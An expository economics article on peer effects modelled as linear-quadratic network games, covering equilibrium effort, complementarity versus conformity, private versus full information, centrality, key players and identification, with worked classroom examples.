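# Peer effects as a game: equilibrium effort in linear-quadratic network games, and when private-information and full-information versions look the same in data

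## What does it mean to treat peer effects as a game?

A peer effect is the influence that members of a group or network have on one another's behaviour. Students study more because their friends do, or start smoking because their classmates smoke. Economists and sociologists try to measure these effects partly because they matter for policy. If effort spreads from student to student, a programme that helps a few of them also helps others. Peer effects can be treated as a game because the influence runs both ways. Ana's best choice depends on Ben's and vice versa, so neither can work out what to do without some view of what the other will do. To describe a game, a theorist lists the players, their possible actions, what each player gains from every combination of actions, and what each player knows when choosing, which studies of peer effects often leave unstated.

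### A classroom in one equation

Suppose that each of the n students in a class chooses how many hours a week to study, and write y_i for the effort of student i. Some classmates matter more to her than others. The weight a_ij measures how much student j's effort matters to student i, and the table of all these numbers is the weights matrix, A. Nobody is her own peer, so a_ii is zero, and each row of A sums to 1, so that Σ_j a_ij y_j is a weighted average of her peers' effort. Her best response, meaning the effort that maximises her utility given what the others do, is then

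y_i = m_i + e_i + β Σ_j a_ij y_j.

The number β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the strength of the peer effect. When the weighted average of her peers' effort rises by one hour, her own best effort rises by β hours. This relationship is linear because utility is assumed to be quadratic. For the whole class, the equation is y = m + e + βAy.

In the simplest classroom, all classmates count equally, so each has weight 1/(n−1). Suppose a class has four students, β = 0.6, and one student's own incentive, m_i + e_i, is 4 hours. If her three classmates study 5, 10 and 15 hours, their average is 10 and her best response is 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 hours. If the classmate who studies 15 hours is instead a close friend who counts twice as much as each of the others, the weights become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the weighted average rises to 11.25, and her best response rises to 4 + 0.6 × 11.25 = 10.75 hours.

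Equal weights are convenient because the researcher needs to know only who sits in which class. But Lewbel, Qu and Tang (2023), in *Social Networks with Unobserved Links*, tested the equal-weights assumption using test scores from Project STAR, a class-size experiment in Tennessee elementary schools, and rejected it.

The other two terms make up the student's own incentive, the effort she would choose if her peers did not influence her. Everyone in the group knows the public part, m_i, which comes from observed characteristics such as family income. The shock, e_i, is the remainder, due to things such as a bad week or an unusual liking for algebra. It averages zero given the public information. The two games below differ in whether her classmates know her shock.

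The public part can itself contain a social influence. With x_i for a student's observed characteristic, a common form is

m_i = γx_i + δ Σ_j a_ij x_j,

where γ measures the effect of her own characteristic and δ the effect of her peers' characteristics. The second of these is a contextual effect: peers matter through who they are, whatever they do. Blume, Brock and colleagues, in *Linear Social Interactions Models* (2015), give the example of well-off families who contribute school supplies or volunteer time to a classroom. They also allow contextual effects to have a separate table of weights, because a whole class may benefit from a parent volunteer while only a student's friends put pressure on her to conform.

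Classmates can also resemble each other without influencing each other. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, uses the term correlated effects for similarities that arise because people share surroundings or have similar backgrounds, as when one good teacher raises the work of a whole class. If the analyst has no measure of the teacher's quality, it becomes part of the shocks, and classmates' shocks are then correlated.

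These distinctions matter when somebody intervenes. Manski gives the example of a tutoring programme that reaches only some students in a school. Suppose Ana and Ben are each other's only peers, β = 0.5, and tutoring raises Ana's own incentive by one hour. Ben responds with an extra half hour, Ana responds with another quarter hour, and so on in ever smaller rounds. A contextual effect produces no such feedback, because tutoring Ana does not change her parents' income. A shared teacher produces none either. To add up the rounds for a whole network, economists use the spillover matrix M, the inverse of I − βA, where I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When everybody has full information, the entry M_ij is the total rise in i's effort from a one-unit rise in j's incentive.

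### What the students know

In the full-information game, which many papers call a game of complete information, every student knows everyone's public part and everyone's shock. The natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a list of efforts, one for each student, in which each effort is a best response to the others. If Ana and Ben each have an own incentive of 5 hours, again with β = 0.5, then both studying 10 hours is an equilibrium, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. If Ana studied 8 hours, Ben would want to study 9, but Ana would then want to study 9.5, so 8 and 9 is not an equilibrium. Students don't have to solve equations for this prediction to hold, as long as each ends up with an effort they wouldn't want to change given what the others chose.

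The private-information game, which many papers call the incomplete-information game, has the same students, weights and utilities, but each student knows only their own shock. If Ben has slept badly all week, Ana does not know, so she responds to the effort she expects from him.

We need three more terms to describe what she ought to expect. A player's type is everything that player knows when choosing. Here, a student's type consists of the public characteristics of the whole class and her own shock. A strategy is a rule that assigns an effort to each type she might be. A common prior is a single probability distribution over everybody's types that all players share before they learn their own. The idea goes back to Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, which mostly assumes that the players' differing beliefs are "consistent", meaning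 that they all derive from one basic distribution. Two students with a common prior agree on how often people have bad weeks, and they can hold different beliefs about Ben's week only if they have seen different things.

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a list of such rules, one per student, in which each rule maximises that student's expected utility given the rules of the others. Students' beliefs about their classmates must therefore match how the classmates behave on average, given what each student knows. This requirement is strong, but Blume, Brock and colleagues (2011) point out in *Identification of Social Interactions* that if beliefs were unrestricted, the theory would be compatible with any pattern of behaviour in which nobody makes a plainly inferior choice.

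Which game is closer to a real classroom probably depends on how much the students know about each other. Four friends who do their homework at one table know far more about each other's weeks than thirty students who meet only for lectures.

### What the analyst can learn

The analyst is the outside researcher, who sees the students' efforts and characteristics and, we assume for now, the network. She does not see the shocks or what the students knew about one another. The question is how much of the game she could recover from an unlimited amount of such data.

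Econometricians developed the language for this problem in the 1940s to study markets. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, starts with a single good whose price and quantity are set where a demand line crosses a supply line. Both lines shift for unrecorded reasons, so the data are a cloud of crossing points. Koopmans then imagines a prankster who knows the true lines. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the mixture as demand, then presents a different mixture as supply. Every data point that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones. As long as the false demand line still slopes down and the false supply line still slopes up, no amount of data on prices and quantities can reveal the switch.

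Koopmans defines a structure as a complete account of how the data arise, consisting of equations with specific numerical values and a specific probability distribution for the unobserved variables. A model is the set of structures the researcher is willing to consider. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of outcomes for every possible value of the variables that the equations take as given. In the classroom, the outcomes are the efforts, and the variables taken as given are the characteristics and the network. By extension, two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of everything the analyst sees. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, conclude that statistical inference cannot recover a feature of the world that the distribution of the data does not imply.

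Blume and colleagues adopt this vocabulary in their 2015 article, where a structure consists of the utility parameters, the two tables of weights and the common prior. It doesn't specify which game the students play, because shocks are always private in their framework. Anyone who wants to compare the two games has to add that to the structure, and must also decide whether the distribution of the shocks may differ between them. This decision matters because assumptions about shocks can determine whether two accounts are distinguishable. Koopmans notes in a footnote, for example, that the prankster could be caught after all if the model required the unseen shifts in demand and supply to be independent of each other, since his mixtures would generally break that rule.

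Koopmans and Reiersol warn against choosing such assumptions for convenience. They argue that a specification should rest on prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps on simplicity, but not on the researcher's wish to identify a particular parameter. The same applies to assumptions about information. An analyst may find private shocks easier to handle, but that isn't evidence about whether classmates talk to each other.

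Two models have a weaker property, equivalence in means, if they imply the same average effort for each student, given the characteristics and network that the analyst sees. They may still differ in everything else, so equivalence in means does not imply full equivalence. Suppose two models of a pair of roommates both predict that each will study 10 hours on average. In one model their departures from 10 are unrelated, and in the other they rise and fall together. A researcher can distinguish the models by computing the correlation between roommates' hours, but not from averages alone. Much applied work uses only averages, or how averages vary with characteristics, so equivalence in means is often the property that matters in practice.

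### How two lines of work met

One line of work began with regressions of individual behaviour on group averages. Its central reference, Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), examined whether data on behaviour can show that a group's average influences its members. Manski's 1991 working paper of the same title has a regression in which a person's expected behaviour depends on personal attributes and on the mean behaviour of a reference group. It explains the name "reflection problem" by likening that mean to a blurred mirror image of individual behaviour. Manski used the term "social equilibrium" for a group mean consistent with the behaviour it induces, but he started with the regression rather than deriving it from players with utilities and information. The regression faced an identification problem, because the effect of peers' behaviour may be impossible to separate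 from that of their characteristics, however many people the researcher observes.

The other line of work began by modeling individual players. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, gave each person a quadratic utility and let influence differ from pair to pair, deliberately departing from the uniform group average of standard peer-effects models. In the Nash equilibrium, a person's effort is proportional to her Bonacich centrality, a measure from sociology that counts the paths leading out from her through the network and gives longer paths less weight. Their game has complete information, as *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) notes before turning to a version in which people respond to what they expect their friends to do. In 2015, Blume and colleagues combined the two lines in a private-information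 network game whose equilibrium has the linear form that applied researchers had been estimating. The group average is the special case with weights 1/(n−1), and this case approaches Manski's regression as groups grow large. Zenou (2026), in *Peer vs. Network Effects*, accordingly treats "peer effects" and "network effects" as coarser and finer descriptions of the same thing.

So the joint framework inherited two different assumptions about information. Network theorists often assume that players know everything, while Blume and colleagues kept the shocks private. One of their examples shows that this difference may matter little in a regression. Bruce Sacerdote studied pairs of roommates at Dartmouth College, relating each student's grades to the ability of both roommates and to the other roommate's grades. Students cannot see their roommates' grades while those grades are still being earned.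 Blume and colleagues ask what the roommates are supposed to have known, since including actual grades in the equation naturally suggests that students respond to what their roommates achieve.

Blume and colleagues split the roommate's grades into an expected part and a surprise. If students respond only to the expected part, the surprise belongs with the unexplained remainder, and the equation describes a private-information game. The usual estimation method doesn't force a choice between the two versions either. Because roommates influence each other, a researcher would normally replace the roommate's actual grades with a prediction based on observed characteristics, which in their view amounts to putting the expected grades into the equation. They conclude that their reading does not distort Sacerdote's analysis. This is puzzling, because a student who knows that her roommate is having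 a terrible term will behave differently from one who has no idea, yet a researcher can end up running the same regression under either assumption.

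## Why does quadratic utility make the best response linear?

We find a student's best response by setting the derivative of her utility with respect to her own effort to zero. The derivative of a quadratic is linear, so her best response is linear in her peers' effort. Economists mostly use one of two quadratic utilities, which give different reasons for studying harder when one's friends do.

### Two reasons to keep up

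The weighted average of student i's peers' effort is ȳ_i = Σ_j a_ij y_j. Her private return, r_i, is what an hour of study is worth to her before she considers its cost or her peers. It depends on both her shock and the public characteristics.

Under complementarity, peers' effort makes one's own effort more productive, perhaps because a friend who has done the reading can explain it. The utility is

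U_i = r_i y_i − ½y_i² + φ y_i ȳ_i.

The second term is a cost that grows ever faster with the hours worked, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much peers add to the return. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r_i − y_i + φȳ_i = 0, and so y_i = r_i + φȳ_i.

This is the best response of the classroom equation, with β = φ and m_i + e_i = r_i.

Under conformity, peers don't make anyone more productive, but it is unpleasant to differ from them:

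U_i = r_i y_i − ½y_i² − (φ/2)(y_i − ȳ_i)².

Here φ can be any positive number. The derivative is r_i − y_i − φ(y_i − ȳ_i), and setting it to zero gives

y_i = r_i/(1+φ) + [φ/(1+φ)] ȳ_i.

Under conformity, β = φ/(1+φ), which stays below 1 however strong the taste for conformity, and m_i + e_i = r_i/(1+φ). φ = 0.5 under complementarity and φ = 1 under conformity both give β = 0.5. In both cases the second derivative is negative, so the solution is a maximum.

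The meaning of m_i + e_i differs slightly between complementarity and conformity. Under complementarity, it is the effort a student would choose if she had no peers. Under conformity, it is r_i/(1+φ), the effort she would choose if she had peers who did not study at all. This is less than r_i, which she would choose if she had no peers.

The linearity of the best response depends as much on the quadratic cost as on the peer term. If the cost of effort were y_i³/3, the complementarity condition would become r_i − y_i² + φȳ_i = 0, and the best response would be the square root of r_i + φȳ_i, which is nonlinear in ȳ_i.

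### Why the two motives look alike

Multiplying out the square in the conformity utility, and dividing everything by 1+φ, gives

[r_i/(1+φ)] y_i − ½y_i² + βy_i ȳ_i − (β/2)ȳ_i².

The first three terms are a complementarity utility with peer-effect strength β and a smaller private return. The last term contains only her peers' effort, which she cannot change, so it does not affect her choice.

An analyst also can't use the smaller private return to detect conformity, because she doesn't observe private returns. She estimates how strongly family income, say, affects effort, and she can't separate the factor 1/(1+φ) from that estimate. Blume and colleagues therefore state that the two models are observationally equivalent if all the row sums of A are equal, and they consider it moot which motive is at work.

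The student can't control the extra term −(β/2)ȳ_i², whether she knows her peers' effort exactly or has to guess it. The two motives therefore produce the same behaviour as each other in both the full-information game and the private-information game. This equivalence between motives doesn't show whether the two games resemble each other.

### The sum of friends' efforts or their average

Equal row sums are natural if students respond to the average of their friends' efforts, which Zenou calls the local-average model. In the model of Ballester and colleagues, which links effort to network position, people respond to the sum of their friends' efforts, so a student with many friends has a larger row sum than a student with few. Zenou calls this version the local-aggregate model.

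Suppose Ana has four friends who each study 10 hours. If she responds to the sum of their hours with φ = 0.1, they add 0.1 × 40 = 4 hours to her effort. If she responds to the average with β = 0.4, they also add 4 hours. Now she makes a fifth friend, who studies only 5 hours. The sum rises to 45, so her friends add 4.5 hours in the first model, but the average falls to 9, so they add only 3.6 in the second. A friend who studies less than the others therefore raises Ana's effort if she responds to the sum and lowers it if she responds to the average. I expect sums to suit cases where each friend brings something extra, such as another offer of a cigarette, and averages to suit cases where people follow a norm.

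The sum also requires a tighter limit on the strength of the peer effect, φ. Zenou shows that if everyone has k friends, φ must be below 1/k, since otherwise each round of responses would be larger than the last.

When row sums are unequal, the complementarity model is equivalent to a conformity model in which φ differs from person to person, as Blume and colleagues point out. For example, if Ben has two friends and Ana now has five, complementarity in sums with φ = 0.1 gives Ben's response to his friends' average effort a slope of 0.2 and Ana's a slope of 0.5. A conformity model reproduces those slopes if φ is 0.25 for Ben and 1 for Ana. Their private returns must also be scaled up, by a factor of 1.25 for Ben and 2 for Ana. A researcher willing to assume that family income has the same effect on everybody's private return could therefore, in principle, tell the motives apart.

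The choice between sums and averages also affects estimation. *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (Wang and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a single network that grows while its members gain more and more friends. If characteristics are independent across people, everyone's friends come to have nearly the same average characteristics, and the usual estimators become biased or converge slowly. Sums avoid this problem as long as some people have more friends than others.

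### The same hours, different welfare

The two motives can lead to identical efforts but different utilities. Suppose that in a study group, Ben and Cara each look only to Ana, and Ana gives each of them a weight of one half. The complementarity case has φ = 0.5 and private returns of 6 for Ana and 3 each for Ben and Cara. The conformity case has φ = 1 and double the private returns, 12 and 6. In both cases, the best responses are 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10 hours for Ana and 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 hours each for Ben and Cara.

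If Ana studied a little more under complementarity, Ben's utility would rise at a rate of φ times his own effort, which is 4 per extra hour, and Cara's would rise at the same rate. Under conformity, Ben already studies less than his norm, and Ana's extra effort would move the norm further away. His utility would change at a rate of φ(8 − 10) = −2 per extra hour, and Cara's would change at the same rate. A little more effort from Ben would help Ana in both cases, at a rate of 2.5 under complementarity and 1 under conformity.

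Nobody in the group takes these effects into account when choosing, so a planner could do better. *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects* (Boucher, Rendall and colleagues, 2022) derives the subsidies that would correct the problem. Under complementarity everyone works too little, so the planner subsidises everyone. Under conformity the planner subsidises people whose peers are above those peers' own norms and taxes people whose peers are below them. In a three-person group like this one, where Ana is in the middle and is the most productive, the planner taxes Ana and subsidises Ben and Cara. If the person in the middle is the least productive, the planner subsidises that person and taxes the other two.

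Under complementarity, there may be no finite best subsidy. When φ = 0.5, the total utility of the group above keeps rising as everybody studies more, so there is no finite best plan. This is an artefact of applying quadratic utility to far more hours than anybody actually works.

A policy can also change effort by different amounts under the two motives. Suppose a school offers a reward that adds one unit to every student's private return. With φ = 0.5 under complementarity, each student first adds one hour, then half an hour because her peers have added one, and so on, for a total of two hours. With φ = 1 under conformity, each student first adds only half an hour, because she does not want to get ahead of the others, and later rounds bring the total to one hour, the same as she would have added without peers. *Some Challenges in the Empirics of the Effects of Networks* (Boucher and Fortin,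 2015) makes this point about the social multiplier, the ratio of a policy's total effect to its direct effect. Many studies compute it as 1/(1−β), which gives 2 in both cases, even though there is no multiplier under pure conformity.

So I think the question of motive matters for recommending a policy, even though it doesn't matter for predicting effort from characteristics.

### Attempts to tell the motives apart

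Ana studies 10 hours in the study group. If she left, she would study 6 hours under complementarity or 12 under conformity, so the group raises her effort in the first model and lowers it in the second. According to Zenou, only the conformity model predicts that the group lowers a highly motivated person's effort. But an analyst who sees Ana only inside the group can't tell from her 10 hours which model applies.

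Boucher and Fortin therefore suggested looking at isolated people, who have no friends in the network. An isolated person has a row sum of 0 while the others have row sums of 1, so the condition for equivalence fails. To see how the method works, put both motives into one utility, with strength φ₁ for complementarity and φ₂ for conformity. The best response is then

y_i = (1 − λ₂)r_i + (λ₁ + λ₂)ȳ_i, where λ₁ = φ₁/(1+φ₂) and λ₂ = φ₂/(1+φ₂).

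An isolated student chooses r_i. Suppose that an extra year of a mother's schooling adds one hour of study among isolated students, but its coefficient in the best response of connected students is only 0.7. Then 1 − λ₂ = 0.7, so the conformity part, λ₂, is 0.3. If the total peer effect is 0.5, the remaining 0.2 is complementarity.

The published version of *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects* (2024) applies this idea to Add Health, a mid-1990s survey that asked American students to name up to ten friends. Of the more than 70,000 students in the sample, about 15 percent named nobody. Assuming that students respond to the average of their friends, Boucher and colleagues estimate a complementarity part of 0.39 and a conformity part of 0.19 for grades. For study effort, the complementarity part is about zero and the conformity part is 0.32. Peer effects on smoking and drinking also appear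 to be mainly conformity. Their preferred model allows the most or least active friends to count for more than the average. In that model, the conformity part for grades falls to 0.06, but the estimates for study effort hardly change.

It makes some sense that the results for grades and study effort differ so much, since a friend's knowledge can improve your marks, while the hours you are seen to work are a matter of fitting in. But the results depend on the assumption that a mother's schooling and every other characteristic affect the private return of isolated and connected students equally. Boucher and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a strong assumption. If students without friends respond more strongly to their home background for some other reason, the method will misclassify the difference as conformity.

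*Quantile Peer Effect Models* (Houndetoungan, 2025) lets friends with low, middling and high outcomes have different effects. In this model, one can estimate the peer effects without isolated students, but not tell whether they come from complementarity or conformity. Even with isolated students, one can recover only the total of each motive, not the split for each kind of friend, because an isolated student lacks all kinds of friends at once. *Identification of Heterogeneous Peer Effects* (2024), which ranks friends by their outcomes, has the same limit.

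Another approach is to look for situations in which the two motives imply different best responses. Lambotte (2025), in *Heterogeneity in peer effects for binary outcomes*, studies yes-or-no choices such as smoking, and allows the discomfort of smoking among non-smokers to differ from the discomfort of abstaining among smokers. With that asymmetry, the two motives are no longer equivalent, and Lambotte rejects pure complementarity using Add Health data on smoking. Pure conformity does better, but it is still rejected at the customary 5 percent significance level and avoids rejection only at levels below 0.2 percent.

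Even with data on isolated students, we can't infer from behaviour whether friends' effort helps or harms a student. Suppose Ana resents hard-working classmates, so that her utility contains an extra term −cȳ_i. She behaves the same as before, with or without friends, but if c is large enough, her friends' effort harms her and the case for subsidising it disappears. Boucher and colleagues asserted in the 2022 version of their paper that only complementarity and conformity can produce a best response that is linear in the average. Zenou, one of the co-authors, now writes that a wide class of utilities can, and Ana's example shows that this later view is right. He suggests experiments that manipulate social norms directly, and considers the general problem open. In their survey *Peer Effects in Networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin likewise conclude that the motives behind peer effects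 are "generally not identified".

### Why only expected effort matters

So far Ana has known what her peers would do. If she does not, she chooses the effort that maximises her expected utility. Write E_i for an expectation based on everything student i knows, including her own shock. Under complementarity her expected utility is

r_i y_i − ½y_i² + φy_i E_i[ȳ_i],

because she knows r_i and chooses y_i herself, so ȳ_i is the only uncertain quantity. Differentiating gives y_i = r_i + φE_i[ȳ_i]. This is the old best response with expected effort in place of actual effort.

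Conformity looks harder because ȳ_i appears inside a square. But the expected value of (y_i − ȳ_i)² is

(y_i − E_i[ȳ_i])² + Var_i(ȳ_i),

where the last term is the variance of her peers' average effort, given what she knows. Since everyone chooses at the same time, her own effort does not affect that variance, and it drops out when she differentiates. With either motive, then,

y_i = m_i + e_i + β Σ_j a_ij E_i[y_j].

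A student's best response depends on her beliefs only through the average effort she expects from her peers, because her marginal utility (the derivative of utility with respect to her own effort) is linear in their effort. If marginal utility has the form g(y_i) + h(y_i)ȳ_i for some functions g and h, its expected value is g(y_i) + h(y_i)E_i[ȳ_i], the same as if she knew her peers' average effort would be E_i[ȳ_i]. Two students who expect the same average therefore respond identically, even if one is much more certain of it than the other.

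Suppose Ben is Ana's only peer and is equally likely to study 4 or 16 hours. If β = 0.5 and m_i + e_i = 5 for Ana, she studies 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 hours, just as she would if Ben were certain to study 10. Under conformity with φ = 1, the uncertainty lowers her expected utility by 18, half the variance of Ben's hours (36), however long she studies. If she learned Ben's hours before choosing, she would study 7 or 13 hours, which also averages 10.

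*Static Applications with Incomplete Information*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on game theory, has the same result for two firms that share a market. Firm 1 does not know firm 2's costs, so it does not know how much firm 2 will produce. If the price is a − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs, and firm 1 has no costs, its profit is (a − q₁ − q₂)q₁ and its best output is (a − E[q₂])/2. The notes warn that responding to the other player's expected action is a common mistake in games where this linearity fails. A footnote adds that the exact condition concerns marginal payoff, not payoff itself. The distinction matters for conformity, where marginal utility is linear in peers' effort but utility is not.

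A small change to the utility is enough to break the result. Let Ben's effort help Ana in proportion to its square, so that her utility is

r_i y_i − ½y_i² + 0.05 y_i ȳ_i².

Her best response is now r_i + 0.05 E_i[ȳ_i²]. If r_i = 5 and she is certain that Ben will study 10 hours, she studies 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 hours. If she thinks Ben is equally likely to study 4 or 16 hours, the expected square is (16 + 256)/2 = 136, and she studies 5 + 0.05 × 136 = 11.8 hours. Ben's expected effort is 10 hours in both cases, so the uncertainty alone makes her study 1.8 hours more.

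In the smoking model, a student's discomfort is proportional to (1 − ȳ_i)² if she smokes and to ȳ_i² if she does not, where ȳ_i is the share of her friends who smoke. If both terms have the same weight, the squares cancel when she compares them, and only the expected share matters. If the weights differ, a square remains, and Lambotte finds that her choice also depends on the variance of her friends' behaviour.

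## What is the equilibrium when everyone knows everything?

In the full-information game, the equilibrium efforts solve the best-response equations of the whole class, y = m + e + βAy. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − βA)y = m + e, and multiplying both sides by the spillover matrix M = (I − βA)⁻¹ gives

y = M(m + e).

Student i's effort is therefore Σ_j M_ij (m_j + e_j), a weighted sum of all students' incentives. A classmate's shock has the same weight as the public part of her incentive, because everyone knows both.

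### Three students in a line

Suppose three students sit in a row and each is influenced only by the students next to her. Student 2, in the middle, gives each neighbour a weight of ½, and the students at the ends each give her a weight of 1. Let β = 0.5.

To find M, raise one student's incentive by an hour and solve for the changes in effort. If the extra hour goes to student 1, the changes z₁, z₂ and z₃ must satisfy

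z₁ = 1 + 0.5z₂, z₂ = 0.25(z₁ + z₃), z₃ = 0.5z₂.

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives z₂ = 0.25(1 + z₂), so z₂ = 1/3, and then z₁ = 7/6 and z₃ = 1/6. These numbers are the first column of M. The same steps for the other two students complete the matrix:

| | Student 1's incentive | Student 2's incentive | Student 3's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of student 1 | 7/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
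| Effort of student 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Effort of student 3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

Now let the students' own incentives, m_i + e_i, be 4, 2 and 3 hours. Student 1 studies (7/6) × 4 + (2/3) × 2 + (1/6) × 3 = 6.5 hours, and the other two rows give 5 and 5.5 hours. Each effort is a best response to the others:

- Student 1: 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5.
- Student 2: 2 + 0.5 × (6.5 + 5.5)/2 = 5.
- Student 3: 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5.

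Student 3's incentive affects student 1, although student 1 pays no attention to her. The influence passes through student 2.

### Chains of influence

The matrix M collects all such indirect influences. As long as the terms shrink fast enough, it equals an infinite sum:

M = I + βA + β²A² + β³A³ + …

(Multiplying the sum by I − βA cancels every term except I.) The first term is each student's response to her own incentive, and the second is her response to her direct peers' incentives. The entry of Aᵏ in row i and column j adds up all chains of k links from i to j, with each chain counted as the product of its link weights.

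The shortest chain from student 1 to student 3 has two links, with weights 1 and ½, so it contributes β² × ½ = 1/8. Four-link chains, which double back once, contribute 1/32 in total, six-link chains contribute 1/128, and so on. The sum is 1/6, as in the table. Student 1's response to her own incentive is 7/6 rather than 1 because the chains that lead back to her add another 1/6.

When each row of A sums to 1, M can also be interpreted through a random walk. A token starts with student i. At each step, the walk ends with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, the current holder, student k, passes the token to peer j with probability a_kj. M_ij is the expected number of times student j holds the token, counting the start. *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs* (2026) uses random walks of this kind to solve linear-quadratic games on random networks that may be infinite.

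The expected number of holders, counting repeats, is 1/(1−β) no matter who starts, so every row of M sums to 1/(1−β). With β = 0.5 the sum is 2, so each student's effort is twice a weighted average of all the incentives. For student 1 the weights are 7/12, 1/3 and 1/12, which give an average of 3.25 and an effort of 6.5 hours.

Because of this averaging, efforts differ less than incentives do. *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks* (Leng, Dong and colleagues, 2020) compares the equilibrium to a low-pass filter from signal processing, which removes sharp differences between neighbours. In the line, the highest incentive is twice the lowest, but the highest effort is only 1.3 times the lowest. If β were 0.95, the three students would study 55.9, 54.6 and 54.9 hours, which are unrealistically high amounts but almost equal.

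### Centrality

The sum of row i of M is student i's Katz-Bonacich centrality, in which each chain is discounted by β for every link. If everyone's incentive is 1, then y = M(m + e) is the list of row sums, which is why effort follows centrality in the model of Ballester and colleagues. Their model also includes a general rivalry, in which everyone's effort reduces everyone's return, and they show that effort is still proportional to centrality. When incentives differ, each chain is weighted by the incentive of the person at its end.

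But centrality in this sense can't rank students who respond to averages, because all the row sums equal 1/(1−β). If the three students in the line all have an incentive of 1, each studies 2 hours. If they instead respond to the sum of their neighbours' efforts, with the same strength of 0.5, the end students study 3 hours and the middle student studies 4. Ballester and colleagues also prove that extra links raise total effort in their model, but extra links change nobody's effort when students respond to averages and have equal incentives.

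When students respond to averages, the columns of M do differ from student to student. An extra hour of incentive for student 2 raises the group's total effort by 2/3 + 4/3 + 2/3 = 8/3 hours, while one for student 1 or student 3 raises it by only 5/3. A student's position in the line therefore affects how much influence she exerts, though not the total she receives.

### The key player

Ballester and colleagues define the key player as the person whose removal would reduce the group's total effort the most. To find her, they calculate a number for each player that they call intercentrality. If b_i is player i's Katz-Bonacich centrality and influence is symmetric (a_ij = a_ji), intercentrality is

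c_i = b_i² / M_ii.

When influence is not symmetric, one of the two factors b_i becomes the sum of column i:

c_i = b_i × (Σ_j M_ji) / M_ii.

These formulas assume that everyone has the same incentive, which we can set to 1. With unequal incentives, player i's effort y_i replaces b_i in the second formula.

The formula holds because a student who leaves affects the others in the same way as one who stays and studies zero hours. Lowering student i's incentive by one hour lowers her effort by M_ii hours, so lowering it by y_i/M_ii hours brings her effort to zero. Each hour taken off her incentive also lowers the group's total effort by the sum of column i of M, so the total falls by y_i/M_ii times that sum, which is the formula.

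In the line, the total is 17 hours. Removing student 2 would lower it by 5 × (8/3)/(4/3) = 10 hours. The other two would then have no peers and would study 4 and 3 hours, which confirms the fall from 17 to 7. Removing student 1 would lower the total by about 9.3 hours, and removing student 3 by about 7.9. Student 2 is therefore the key player, despite having the lowest incentive and studying the least.

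The calculation assumes that when student 1 leaves, student 2 keeps a weight of ½ on student 1's effort, which is now zero. If she moved all her weight to student 3 instead, the total would fall by only 7 hours. Student 2 would still be the key player, but when students respond to their peers' average effort, a researcher has to decide which assumption is right before using the formula.

The strength of the peer effect can also change who the key player is. Ballester and colleagues give an example with eleven players, in which one player is the only bridge between two tight groups of five. Each player responds to the sum of their neighbors' efforts. When the peer effect is 0.1, a player next to the bridge has both the highest centrality and the highest intercentrality. At 0.2, close to the limit of about 0.213 for that network, that player still has the highest centrality, 9.17 against 8.33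 for the bridge. But the bridge now has the highest intercentrality, 41.67 against 40.33, because long chains matter more and many of them pass through the bridge. The best pair to remove at 0.2 does not include the bridge, so removing the best individual first would not find that pair.

### When is there exactly one equilibrium?

The infinite sum for M converges only if the rounds of response die out, which depends on the eigenvalues of A. A number μ is an eigenvalue of A if Av = μv for some pattern of efforts v that is not all zero. If the students depart from equilibrium in that pattern, one round of best responses multiplies the departure by βμ. Ballester and colleagues show that M exists and has no negative entries exactly when β times the largest eigenvalue is below 1, and that the game then has a single equilibrium. When influence is not symmetric, the condition uses the spectral radius,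 the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

When each row of A sums to 1, the largest eigenvalue is 1. The pattern in which everyone departs by the same amount has this eigenvalue, and no pattern can have a larger one, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it. The condition is then β < 1, which we have assumed throughout. If the three students in the line responded to sums instead of averages, the largest eigenvalue would be √2, and β would have to be below about 0.71.

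Beyond the limit, the equations may still have a solution, but it makes little sense as a prediction. Suppose Ana and Ben are each other's only peers, each with an incentive of 5 hours, and β = 1.5. The only solution has each of them studying −10 hours, since 5 + 1.5 × (−10) = −10. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, point out that if effort can take any value, a single equilibrium exists for almost every strength of influence, but it is stable only when the eigenvalue condition holds. If Ana moved from −10 to −9, Ben would want −8.5 and Ana would then want −7.75, so each response would take them further from −10.

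If effort can't be negative, Ana and Ben have no equilibrium, because each always wants to study more in response to the other. A cap on hours restores an equilibrium. If the cap is 60 hours a week, both study 60. Bramoullé and Kranton report a result by Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan that the equilibrium is unique in games like this, where everyone's effort encourages everyone else's and hours are capped.

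### A floor at zero, and efforts that replace each other

The floor at zero hours can matter even when β is below 1. Suppose student 1 in the line dislikes studying so much that her incentive is −3 rather than 4. The formula gives −1.67 hours for her and 2.67 hours for student 2. In equilibrium, student 1 studies zero hours and student 2 studies 3.14, because student 1 can't pull the average any lower. If her incentive fell slightly further, the others would study the same hours as before. Bramoullé and Kranton compare a person at the floor to a dam, since shocks from one side of the network don't pass through her to the other. With the floor, there is still exactly one equilibrium when β is below 1, but effort is no longer a linear function of the shocks.

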